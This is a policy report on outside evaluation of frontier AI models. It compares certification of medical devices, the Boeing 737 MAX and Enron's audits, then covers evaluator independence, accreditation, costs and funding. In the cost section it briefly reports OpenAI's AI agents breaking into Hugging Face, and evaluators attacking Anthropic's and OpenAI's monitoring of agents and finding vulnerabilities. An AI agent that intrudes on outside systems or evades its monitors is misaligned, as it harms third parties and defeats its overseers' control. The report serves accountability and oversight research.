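An American aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so the law allows it to delegate checks to qualified people, including the manufacturer's own employees. It has done so for over 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. Under the current scheme, the manufacturer runs a unit of staff who act on the FAA's behalf but are paid by the company. They are meant to handle familiar, low-risk items and leave anything novel or safety-critical to the FAA.

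In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, for about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers.

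Boeing surveyed those employees in November 2016, and 39% of the more than 520 who took part said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the investigation, add that 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97% understood how to report such pressure, but that does not mean they were willing to do so. The committee also found cases where these employees knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

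Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language about Boeing is harsh. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general came to similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means the process itself let a dangerous aircraft through.

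Boeing certified the MAX as a variant of an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967, and this was part of the trouble. The assessment of a variant concentrates on the changes and the areas they affect. In a review commissioned by the FAA, authorities from several countries warned that this approach may miss how a seemingly small change affects the whole aircraft and its crew. A separate committee set up by the transport secretary interviewed experts, all of whom thought a completely new certificate would not have made the MAX safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The dispute matters for AI because the Code of Practice's "similarly safe" exemption also relies on a developer's comparison with an older product.

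Delegating certification work to manufacturers had seemed reasonable before the 737 MAX crashes. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. The House committee thought this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules. Among other changes, it required the FAA to approve the individuals whom large aircraft manufacturers appoint to do certification work on its behalf.

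### Company accounts, where a public board inspects the auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts every year. Each company hires and pays its auditor, who has access to its books and staff and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present its finances fairly.

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated the collapse found that Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Andersen also did some of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron called this combination of roles "an integrated audit". Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on transactions with partnerships that made Enron's finances look healthier than they were, and then audited the results.

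Andersen's staff had many misgivings about Enron's accounting, but they kept these from the board and approved the accounts anyway. When one senior partner, Carl Bass, raised objections, Enron had him removed from his role overseeing its audit. The consulting income does not prove that Andersen approved the accounts for the money, though the chairman of Enron's audit committee conceded that auditors who admitted to being too close to management "would not last very long". The subcommittee put much of the blame on Enron's directors. None of the audit committee members it interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen directly.

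The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned (The Washington Times, *Arthur Andersen*). The Congressional Research Service's *Enron* compares several reforms that Congress considered that year. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring its auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors.

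The companies still pay their auditors, so the reform left the original conflict of interest in place and added a board to inspect the auditors' work. An AI evaluator who advises a developer on its safeguards and later tests them would have much the same conflict as Andersen, and no board would inspect the evaluator's work.

### The sectors compared

| | Higher-risk medical device (EU) | Airliner (US) | Listed company's accounts (US) | General-purpose AI model |
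|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | EU law, with detail from standards bodies | The FAA | Public and private boards under the financial regulator | Mostly the developer, within the outlines of the EU Code and state laws |
| Who picks the assessor? | The manufacturer | The law names the FAA; the manufacturer appoints staff for delegated checks | A committee of the company's independent directors | Usually the developer |
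| Who pays? | The manufacturer | Taxpayers for FAA staff, the manufacturer for its own | The company | The developer, donors or a government |
| Who accredits the assessor? | A national authority, with EU involvement | The FAA authorises the manufacturer's unit | States license accountants; the oversight board registers and inspects firms | Nobody |
| What access does the assessor have? | Technical file, factory and samples, sometimes without notice | Design data and test flights, but the FAA relies on the manufacturer for much of it | Books, records and staff | What the developer agrees to, except in a Commission evaluation |
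| Can the assessor stop a sale? | Yes, by refusing a certificate | Yes, the FAA can; the delegated staff can refuse to sign | Not directly, but an unfavourable opinion can cut a company off from investors | No, though the Commission can restrict a model in the EU |
| What happens after sale? | Yearly audits, incident reports, recall | Incident reports, mandatory repairs, grounding | A new audit each year, corrected accounts | Some incident reporting; repeat evaluations mostly at the developer's choice |

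Companies in other sectors also commonly choose and pay their own assessors. General-purpose AI differs in that nobody approves the assessors, and most of them have no right to see anything and no power to delay a release.

### Whether a model can be certified like a device

The manufacturer of a medical device states what the device is for, and a notified body judges whether it is safe for that use. An AI developer can publish a usage policy, but many of the worst risks arise when a user ignores the policy or the developer loses control of the model. EU product law requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse, but nobody could list every foreseeable misuse of a general-purpose model. The AI Act avoids this problem by certifying systems with a defined use. This works for job-application software but doesn't cover dangers that come from the model itself.

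Certification also depends on the design staying the same. Under EU rules, a substantially modified product counts as new and may need a fresh assessment. The test for substantial modification, which Cooley (2022) describes, has three parts: whether the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, whether the hazard has changed or the risk has risen, and whether the product is being made available on the market. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* notes that a similar three-part test now covers software changes.

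The invented model Larch Lite would probably meet this test, because further training raised its cyber risk in a way that an assessment of the original version would not have covered. An assessor would have to start again. Certifying a high-risk medical device often takes more than a year, and a frontier developer may replace its model several times in that period. A rule about modifications would also miss new abilities that users draw out of an unchanged model. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

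Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for a change that the provider described in advance and the first assessment covered. This would help with routine updates, but developers of frontier models often cannot predict what more training will do.

Aircraft designs also change more than the comparison with AI models suggests. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of the original 737, and the problems in its certification involved the part that was new.

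These difficulties lead some people to think that certifying models is premature. A certificate needs a pass mark, and evaluators do not yet know what score on a biology or hacking test makes a model safe enough to sell. An official standard written now might lock in weak tests, and developers would train their models to pass them. Worse, a certificate could make customers and regulators less careful. The CE mark on PIP implants reassured the women who received them, but it was very weak evidence that the implants were safe.

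Supporters of certification can reply that other sectors certify or audit organisations as well as products. The notified body audits the implant manufacturer's quality system, and the FAA's scheme depends on the agency approving a unit within the manufacturer. Financial audit is perhaps the closest parallel. A large company has no single fixed purpose and changes every day, yet an auditor can give a useful opinion on its accounts for a particular year without promising that the business is sound. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse if those conditions stopped being met. The Illinois audits also examine the company.

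Auditing an organisation is useful, but it does not replace testing what it makes. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system while PIP filled its implants with the wrong silicone. After the first MAX crash, a draft review by FAA staff found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with the regulations. An auditor who checks only an AI company's procedures could make either mistake. To avoid them, the auditor would also have to test some of the models, preferably ones it chose itself and with little notice.

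The arguments against certifying a model as safe are strong, but they are much weaker against regular outside examination of its developer. Some of what older sectors do after an examination doesn't require a pass mark. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the repairs. A regulator could require a developer to answer each serious finding in writing, and send the evaluator back to check the fix, long before anyone agrees on how safe a model has to be.

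## Choosing a competent and independent evaluator

There is no list of government-approved evaluators for general-purpose AI like the one from which makers of breast implants choose their assessors. So whoever commissions an evaluation, usually the developer, has to judge whether a candidate is competent and independent, and readers of the results have to decide whether to trust that judgement. The main written criteria are in the EU's Code of Practice and in a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves.

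### Defining the job

The choice of evaluator depends first on the risk, because nobody is qualified to evaluate "AI safety" in general. Larch Lite, the invented model from the earlier example, lost its exemption for cyberattacks when further training let it work unattended for days. Its developer therefore needs to know what a criminal could do by leaving the model running inside a company's network over a weekend. To find out, it needs evaluators who have built long hacking tasks for AI agents, rather than experts on phishing emails.

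A developer that skips this step may hire the specialists who are easiest to find, and their specialism then determines which risks get examined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code sets three qualifications for an outside evaluator:

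1. It has significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
2. It has appropriate information security.
3. It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs any.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives examples of the expertise individual evaluators might have. They might have a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk. They might have designed an evaluation method that is widely used or peer-reviewed. Or they might have worked for three years in a directly relevant field, with some allowance for fields that are too new for that. Any one of these can be enough, so a virologist who has never tested a model could qualify. The Code addresses this by requiring the team as a whole to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk.

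The Code drafted by Samwald and colleagues lets a developer rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. A careful developer would still ask who will do the tests and how many days each person will spend on them.

Track records can be hard to check because evaluators do much of their best work under confidentiality agreements. The AI Office has not settled how to handle this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026 for a workshop on embedded evaluators, asks how to take such work into account.

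### The search

The Code suggests a four-week public call and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer should allow at least eight weeks, plus any time for negotiation. The call should state the risk, the kind of test, the access on offer and the dates, because a small team can't tell from a phrase like "safety evaluation of a frontier model" whether it could do the job.

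The developer can also approach candidates directly. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The AI Office has a Network of Evaluators, but membership is not proof of quality. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for an earlier workshop explains that people joined the network by taking part in a workshop and agreeing to be members. Smaller developers can ask the AI Office for help finding an evaluator.

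### What counts as independent

Under the Code, an "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contract terms and a conflict-of-interest policy to protect that freedom.

The definition doesn't specify how much money makes an evaluator dependent. A fee alone presumably doesn't, since otherwise no paid evaluator could qualify, but an evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would be hard to defend as independent. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the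 experts were broadly positive but suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, is more detailed. The Forum published it in December 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, and METR's report on the four companies includes a completed checklist. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the independence clauses for gaps and argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that an evaluator could satisfy the checklist and still have serious conflicts of interest.

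| AEF-1 clause | What it requires | What it misses, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the developer's competitors |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly discloses relevant conflicts of interest | No checklist question would catch a sister who owns shares in the developer |
| 2.4(3) | The evaluator discloses any stake that a competitor owns in it | The competitor may keep the stake |
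| 2.4(5) | The evaluator states whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Jobs that ended recently, past consulting and pending job offers |

The last gap has mattered in practice. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Transluce's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a co-author who had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. Medical and scientific publishers usually ask about past interests as well. The journal *PNAS*, for example, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

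The clause on competitors may already apply to Goodfire, one of the evaluators embedded at OpenAI, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Code's definition has a similar gap because it covers only dependence on the developer that commissions the evaluation.

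These criticisms of the checklist are fair, but they are a little unfair to the standard. Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose all relevant conflicts, and a job offer is obviously one. METR did disclose the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. But an evaluator with something to hide could answer every specific question truthfully and omit any other conflicts. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict. American heart associations go further when they write treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose drug competes with one under discussion may join the debate but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

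In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter with stricter terms for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it at first, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts. Frontier companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make a payment depend on the findings.
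2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and funding continues if the findings are bad.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees.

The first condition covers ownership by any frontier company, so it partly closes the gap concerning competitors, though a minority stake like Anthropic's might not count as ownership. The fourth addresses an evaluator's incentive to be lenient with one model in order to be invited to test the next, which questions about shares or jobs can't reveal.

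The letter isn't binding, and some of the people who wrote and signed it are evaluators who would benefit if companies adopted its terms. Professions often write their own rules, as American accountants largely did before the Enron scandal.

### What accreditation would add

AEF-1 relies on evaluators to report on themselves, whereas under accreditation an outside body would check them. Testing laboratories can already be accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020. An accreditation body, usually a national one, visits the organisation, watches it work, and returns periodically.

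A model evaluation that produces a score resembles a laboratory test. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to show that their methods measure what they are supposed to, estimate the uncertainty of their results, and monitor their performance against other laboratories where they can. For AI, this might mean that several evaluators test the same model on the same hacking tasks and find out why their scores differ. Neither AEF-1's independence clauses nor the Code's three qualifications require anything like this.

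ISO/IEC 17020 fits work that depends more on professional judgement, such as deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate for the way it uses a model. It requires an inspection body to keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including its staff's personal relationships. In the strictest of the standard's three classes of independence, the body can't design, make, supply or maintain the things it inspects, so an evaluator that had helped build a model's safeguards couldn't inspect them.

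Accreditation also covers only specific kinds of work. The Coalition for Health AI certifies laboratories that test medical AI and lets them use its logo only on reports of work within their accredited scope (Hill, 2025, *CHAI Assurance Resource Certification Manual*). If the same rule applied to general-purpose AI, an evaluator accredited only for cyberattack tests could not put the accreditor's logo on a report about biological weapons.

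Accreditation would not settle which tests are worth running. An accredited laboratory can measure the wrong thing precisely, and evaluators still disagree about how to get a model's best performance. An accreditation body could start with the requirements on impartiality, security and record-keeping, which don't depend on resolving those questions.

### The dispute over METR's ties

Most of the criticism of evaluators' independence in 2026 concerned their personal connections more than their contracts. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Critics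 also pointed to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement think AI could wipe out humanity.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a good answer to the charge that an investigator's spouse was helping to govern the company under investigation, but it leaves open whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the seat. The funding point doesn't address the complaint, which wasn't about money. Nobody Curi quotes offers evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

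Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees the same pattern across the Forum's members. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and donors linked to effective altruism have funded the growth of many of these organisations. Two evaluators that agree may be less independent of each other than they appear.

The complaints about METR concern opposite errors. An evaluator might be too lenient if its staff have friends and former colleagues at a company, and too alarmed if they believe that AI threatens humanity. Some White House officials and AI executives worry about the ties to companies, while a reader who already thinks the dangers are exaggerated will worry more about the movement that holds this belief. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because they may affect different questions or different people on the team.

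AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by pointing out that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a strong argument, because a rule against every friendship, marriage and former job would exclude many of the people who know how to do the evaluations. But it only explains why the ties exist, and doesn't show that they are harmless. Even an organisation of 30 people can usually keep one person off an investigation, and disclosing a tie takes only a sentence.

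METR's record on independence is mixed. It has publicly contradicted Anthropic over a warning threshold, but it also left some unflattering claims out of its report on four companies, partly to keep on good terms with them. Any evaluator that needs the companies' cooperation would feel that pressure, even if its staff had no personal ties to Anthropic.

Large consultancies are another option, with thousands of staff, few links to effective altruism and long experience of reviewing how companies are run. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, and Anthropic has hired Accenture. But such firms often want to sell the developers other services, or earn money by installing the developers' models for customers, which gives them a stake in those models' reputation. Arthur Andersen had a similar commercial conflict when it sold Enron consulting services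 while auditing its accounts, though it had no ideological ties to the company. Desai, whose own firm sells assessments, says that neither technical nor assurance experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

A cooling-off period would keep people from evaluating a company for some time after leaving it. *PNAS*'s 48-month period is easy to follow as a disclosure rule, but a ban of that length would cover almost the whole history of the field. In December 2026, it would reach back to December 2022, before the first evaluation on METR's own list. A one-year ban might be tolerable. The rule would also have to cover evaluators who go to work for a company they evaluated, since they may be thinking about a future job there while evaluating it. Under American law, an accounting firm generally can't audit a company for a year if someone from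 its audit team leaves to become the company's chief executive or finance chief. The AI Office has put both cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators on the agenda for its January 2027 workshop.

Using several evaluators for each model, as the open letter recommends, makes one team's bias less likely to determine the result. This helps less if the teams share donors and board members, or if they all hope the developer will invite them back. It also requires more evaluators, who are scarce, and the developer could quote whichever report it likes best unless all of them are published.

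A third party could assign the evaluator, so that the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to provide accreditation and funding and to protect evaluators' independence. The body would need to know what each evaluator is good at, and it would attract lobbying. A developer might reasonably object to giving an unreleased model to people it had no say in choosing. Perhaps the best compromise is to let the developer reject a candidate for a stated security reason but not name the replacement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. Evaluators would then depend less on any single company, but the Forum is the developers'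 own industry body.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These companies have the expertise, but they also have more reason than other evaluators to find fault with a rival's model, or to go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment.

Accreditation would give developers a list of evaluators to choose from. Interface, a Berlin think tank, wants the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme and actively oversee the evaluators in it. Strict requirements could shut out new organisations in a field that needs more of them, while lax ones would give weak evaluators official approval. Official status also does not guarantee that an evaluator will detect problems. TÜV Rheinland was a designated notified body throughout the years when PIP sold its defective breast implants.

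That is the main reason to also have an "auditor of auditors", a public body that would inspect evaluators' working papers and repeat some of their tests, as the accounting oversight board does with audit firms. It would need a law giving it access to confidential material and would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators. The AI Office could eventually take on this role in Europe, but its evaluation unit is too small to do so while also enforcing the Act. Government experts need vetting too, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has asked the EU to strengthen the independence and competence criteria in its draft rules for outside experts.

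### Choosing between three candidates

Three fictional candidates respond to the call for evaluators from the developer of Larch Lite. Kestrel is a small non-profit, Halden a global consultancy and Tarn a university research group.

| | Kestrel | Halden | Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in cyberattacks | Built a widely used test of AI hacking | 40 professional hackers | Published a peer-reviewed test of AI hacking |
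| Experience evaluating models | Four years | None | Three years |
| Information security | Passed an outside review | Excellent | Shared university servers |
| Confidentiality | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Money | Takes no fees; a major donor owns shares in a rival developer | Sold the developer €6 million of consulting last year | No ties |
| People | Of five proposed staff, one left the developer eight months ago and one is discussing a job there | Designed Larch Lite's monitoring | No ties |

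Halden has the most people and the best security, but it does not meet the Code's first qualification because it has never evaluated a model. It could fix that by hiring. Its bigger problem is that it designed the monitoring, which is one of the safeguards under test. The Code's definition of independence might not exclude Halden, since €6 million hardly makes a global firm dependent. The open letter's bar on other significant business would exclude it, and the developer turns Halden down.

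Kestrel meets all three qualifications. It could answer "no" to AEF-1's employment question for all five people, because none of them works for the developer today. The developer asks about employment in the past year and discussions about future jobs anyway, and Kestrel takes the two people concerned off the project. The remaining three are a small team for tests that run for days at a time. Kestrel also agrees to disclose its donor's shares in the rival.

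Tarn is the most independent of the three but fails on security. The developer can solve this by lending Tarn secured computers in its own office. The developer could then record everything the group tried, so the contract has to repeat the Code's commitment that developers won't store or analyse evaluators' tests without express permission.

The developer appoints both Kestrel and Tarn. If it had chosen evaluators by their total points across all criteria, Halden's size and security could have made up for its conflict of interest. The AI Office's scoring system will have the same weakness unless it sets a separate minimum for independence.

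Before work starts, the contracts should specify the scope of the evaluation, who will carry it out, what access they will have, and at least 20 business days for testing. They should give each evaluator control over its conclusions, state what it may publish, and rule out any payment that depends on the result. So that the evaluators worry less about being invited back, the developer could hire both up front for its next three models, with termination allowed only for a breach of security or confidentiality.

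## What evaluation costs and who pays

An outside evaluation of a single risk, such as the cyberattack tests on the invented model Larch Lite, probably costs several hundred thousand dollars. A more precise estimate is difficult because evaluators rarely publish their costs and some of the largest are never billed. METR, for example, charges developers nothing. Its donors pay the salaries, and the developers supply much of the computing.

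### The parts of the bill

Staff time is usually the biggest cost, though some of the best-documented evaluations used very little. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In October METR reported a third case, in which one person from each organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring.

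Both three-week exercises found new vulnerabilities, so a small amount of skilled labour can be very useful. The Hugging Face investigation was too large for its team, so the evaluators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Government budgets give a rough idea of what a permanent team costs. Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, or at most £660,000 per technical employee. This overstates salaries because the budget also covers computing, support staff and grants to other organisations. The EU buys some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 its AI Office put out a tender worth about €9 million, in six lots, for technical help with assessing systemic risks.

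Computing costs vary the most. A team led from Princeton University reported in 2025 that about 21,700 attempts by AI agents had cost around $40,000, or less than $2 each. An agent that works on a company's network for days uses far more computing than one of those attempts. Evaluators also have to repeat each task, because a model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and they have to run the tasks again for every new round of elicitation.

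Evaluators need human participants to answer some questions, such as whether a model helps a novice more than a search engine does. They also compare models' performance with people's. In 2025 METR had skilled people attempt the software tasks it sets for AI agents, and their 563 attempts took over 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost over $150,000 before any models were tested, although METR can reuse the results for later models. Studies in which novices work in a biology laboratory cost more per person because they need equipment and supervision.

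There is little public information on what secure facilities cost, but evaluators clearly need them. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators can shift part of the cost of secure facilities to the developer by working on its premises.

The developer's staff also have to prepare the model, answer questions and negotiate the contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving time by using standard contracts, so that lawyers do not have to draft each one from scratch, and by naming an employee to coordinate the visit.

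### A budget for Larch Lite

Larch Lite's developer appointed two evaluators, one of them the non-profit Kestrel. The budget below is for Kestrel's part of the work. The amounts are invented but meant to be realistic. Testing lasts 20 business days, and the team spends another 20 on preparation and writing.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's staff | Three people for 40 days, at $2,000 a day each including overheads | $240,000 |
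| Computing | 40 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each, under five different set-ups, at $50 an attempt | $100,000 |
| Human participants | Ten professional hackers try the same tasks for 40 hours each, at $150 an hour | $60,000 |
| Secure facilities | Isolated test network, secured computers and an outside security check | $40,000 |
| Developer's staff | 60 days of engineers', managers' and lawyers' time, at $2,500 a day | $150,000 |
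| **Total** | | **$590,000** |

The total depends most on the cost of computing. If each attempt cost $500 instead of $50, the evaluation would cost $1.49 million. The budget also assumes that Kestrel already has the 40 tasks, and writing good new ones could easily take longer than running them.

Kestrel takes no fees, so its donors pay $340,000 for staff, participants and facilities. The developer covers the other $250,000, including $100,000 of computing that Kestrel would otherwise have to buy. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can therefore still rely on them for a good part of its costs.

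Evaluation is cheap compared with training a frontier model. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and newer models can cost far more. Kestrel's evaluation would add less than 0.6% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Evaluating all four risks named in the Code of Practice would add about 2.4% if each evaluation cost the same. The proportion is much higher for a small change to an existing model. If the extra training of Larch Lite cost $3 million, a single evaluation would add a fifth to that cost. This is the best economic argument for the Code's "similarly safe" exemption.

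Kestrel's budget is close to the US Food and Drug Administration's standard fee for reviewing an application to sell a medical device in the highest risk class, which was about $541,000 in the 2025 fiscal year. (Notified bodies in the EU generally bill by the hour or day, so the total depends on the device.) But the FDA fee pays for a review of tests the manufacturer has already paid for, whereas most of Kestrel's budget goes on running tests. The manufacturer may also sell the device for ten years, while a frontier developer might need another evaluation within months.

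### Who pays now

Developers do most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Outsiders did at most about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

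The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses outside evaluations that developers leave out of their system cards and donations made anonymously. The headline percentage is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort, so a quiz that takes an afternoon counts as much as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards. Data on who funds evaluations also cannot show whether any funder influenced a result. Some concentration is to be expected because the field has few specialists and few donors who want to pay for this work.

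Depending on a few donors makes an evaluator's income unstable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million in 2024. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Redwood had savings and kept working. A younger organisation might have had to close or accept money it would rather have refused.

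### Donations

METR is the best-known example of an evaluator that relies on donations. It turns down money from AI companies and from employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control.

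METR refuses company money, but in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer that disliked METR's findings could not cut its funding, but could still stop inviting METR to evaluate its models.

An evaluator funded by donations can still have financial ties to the AI industry, though the ties described here do not show bias. METR's stated rule on donations covers employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors. One of its supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big investment round. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also builds tests for models, discloses on its *support us* page that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It charges industry partners at least what consultants would, so that its donors do not subsidise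 companies.

Philanthropy is also a poor way to fund legally required audits. Donors fund work on the risks that interest them, and none of them has to pay when a new law requires a hundred more audits.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced its embedded-evaluation partnership with Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation As Safety Concerns Rise* (2026).

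Anthropic describes the $2 billion as investment in "building capacity", which could include training and hiring people, so it is not the price of an evaluation. The company also says it "expects to invest", which is weaker than a promise. If it does spend its half evenly, that would be $200 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of the AI Security Institute.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pool or from government. It chose direct payment because neither source of funding exists yet. A month later, Anthropic listed independence among the things an evaluator needs. It said an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

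Accenture is probably financially independent of Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be around 0.3% of its revenue. A small non-profit that earned the same fee would be far more dependent. The bigger worry is Accenture's other ties to Anthropic. Stanciuc notes that it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture would find it awkward to report that Claude was unsafe after building so much of its own work on it, and more awkward if it also recommends Claude to its clients.

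Anthropic deserves credit for stating the problem openly, and waiting for a perfect funding system could have meant years without embedded evaluators. But a developer that considers direct payment second best could reduce the damage now, for example by letting a third party decide when to end the contract.

### Government, levies and insurers

Government funding means evaluators don't have to depend on developers for money, and a state body can work on risks that interest no donor or customer. It is especially well suited to paying for new tests, because many evaluators can use the same test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes four ways to develop a test: a government can build it, hire contractors or give grants to outside groups, or the AI companies can build it themselves. Government funding is vulnerable to politics, since a new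 minister can cut the budget, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome bad news about them.

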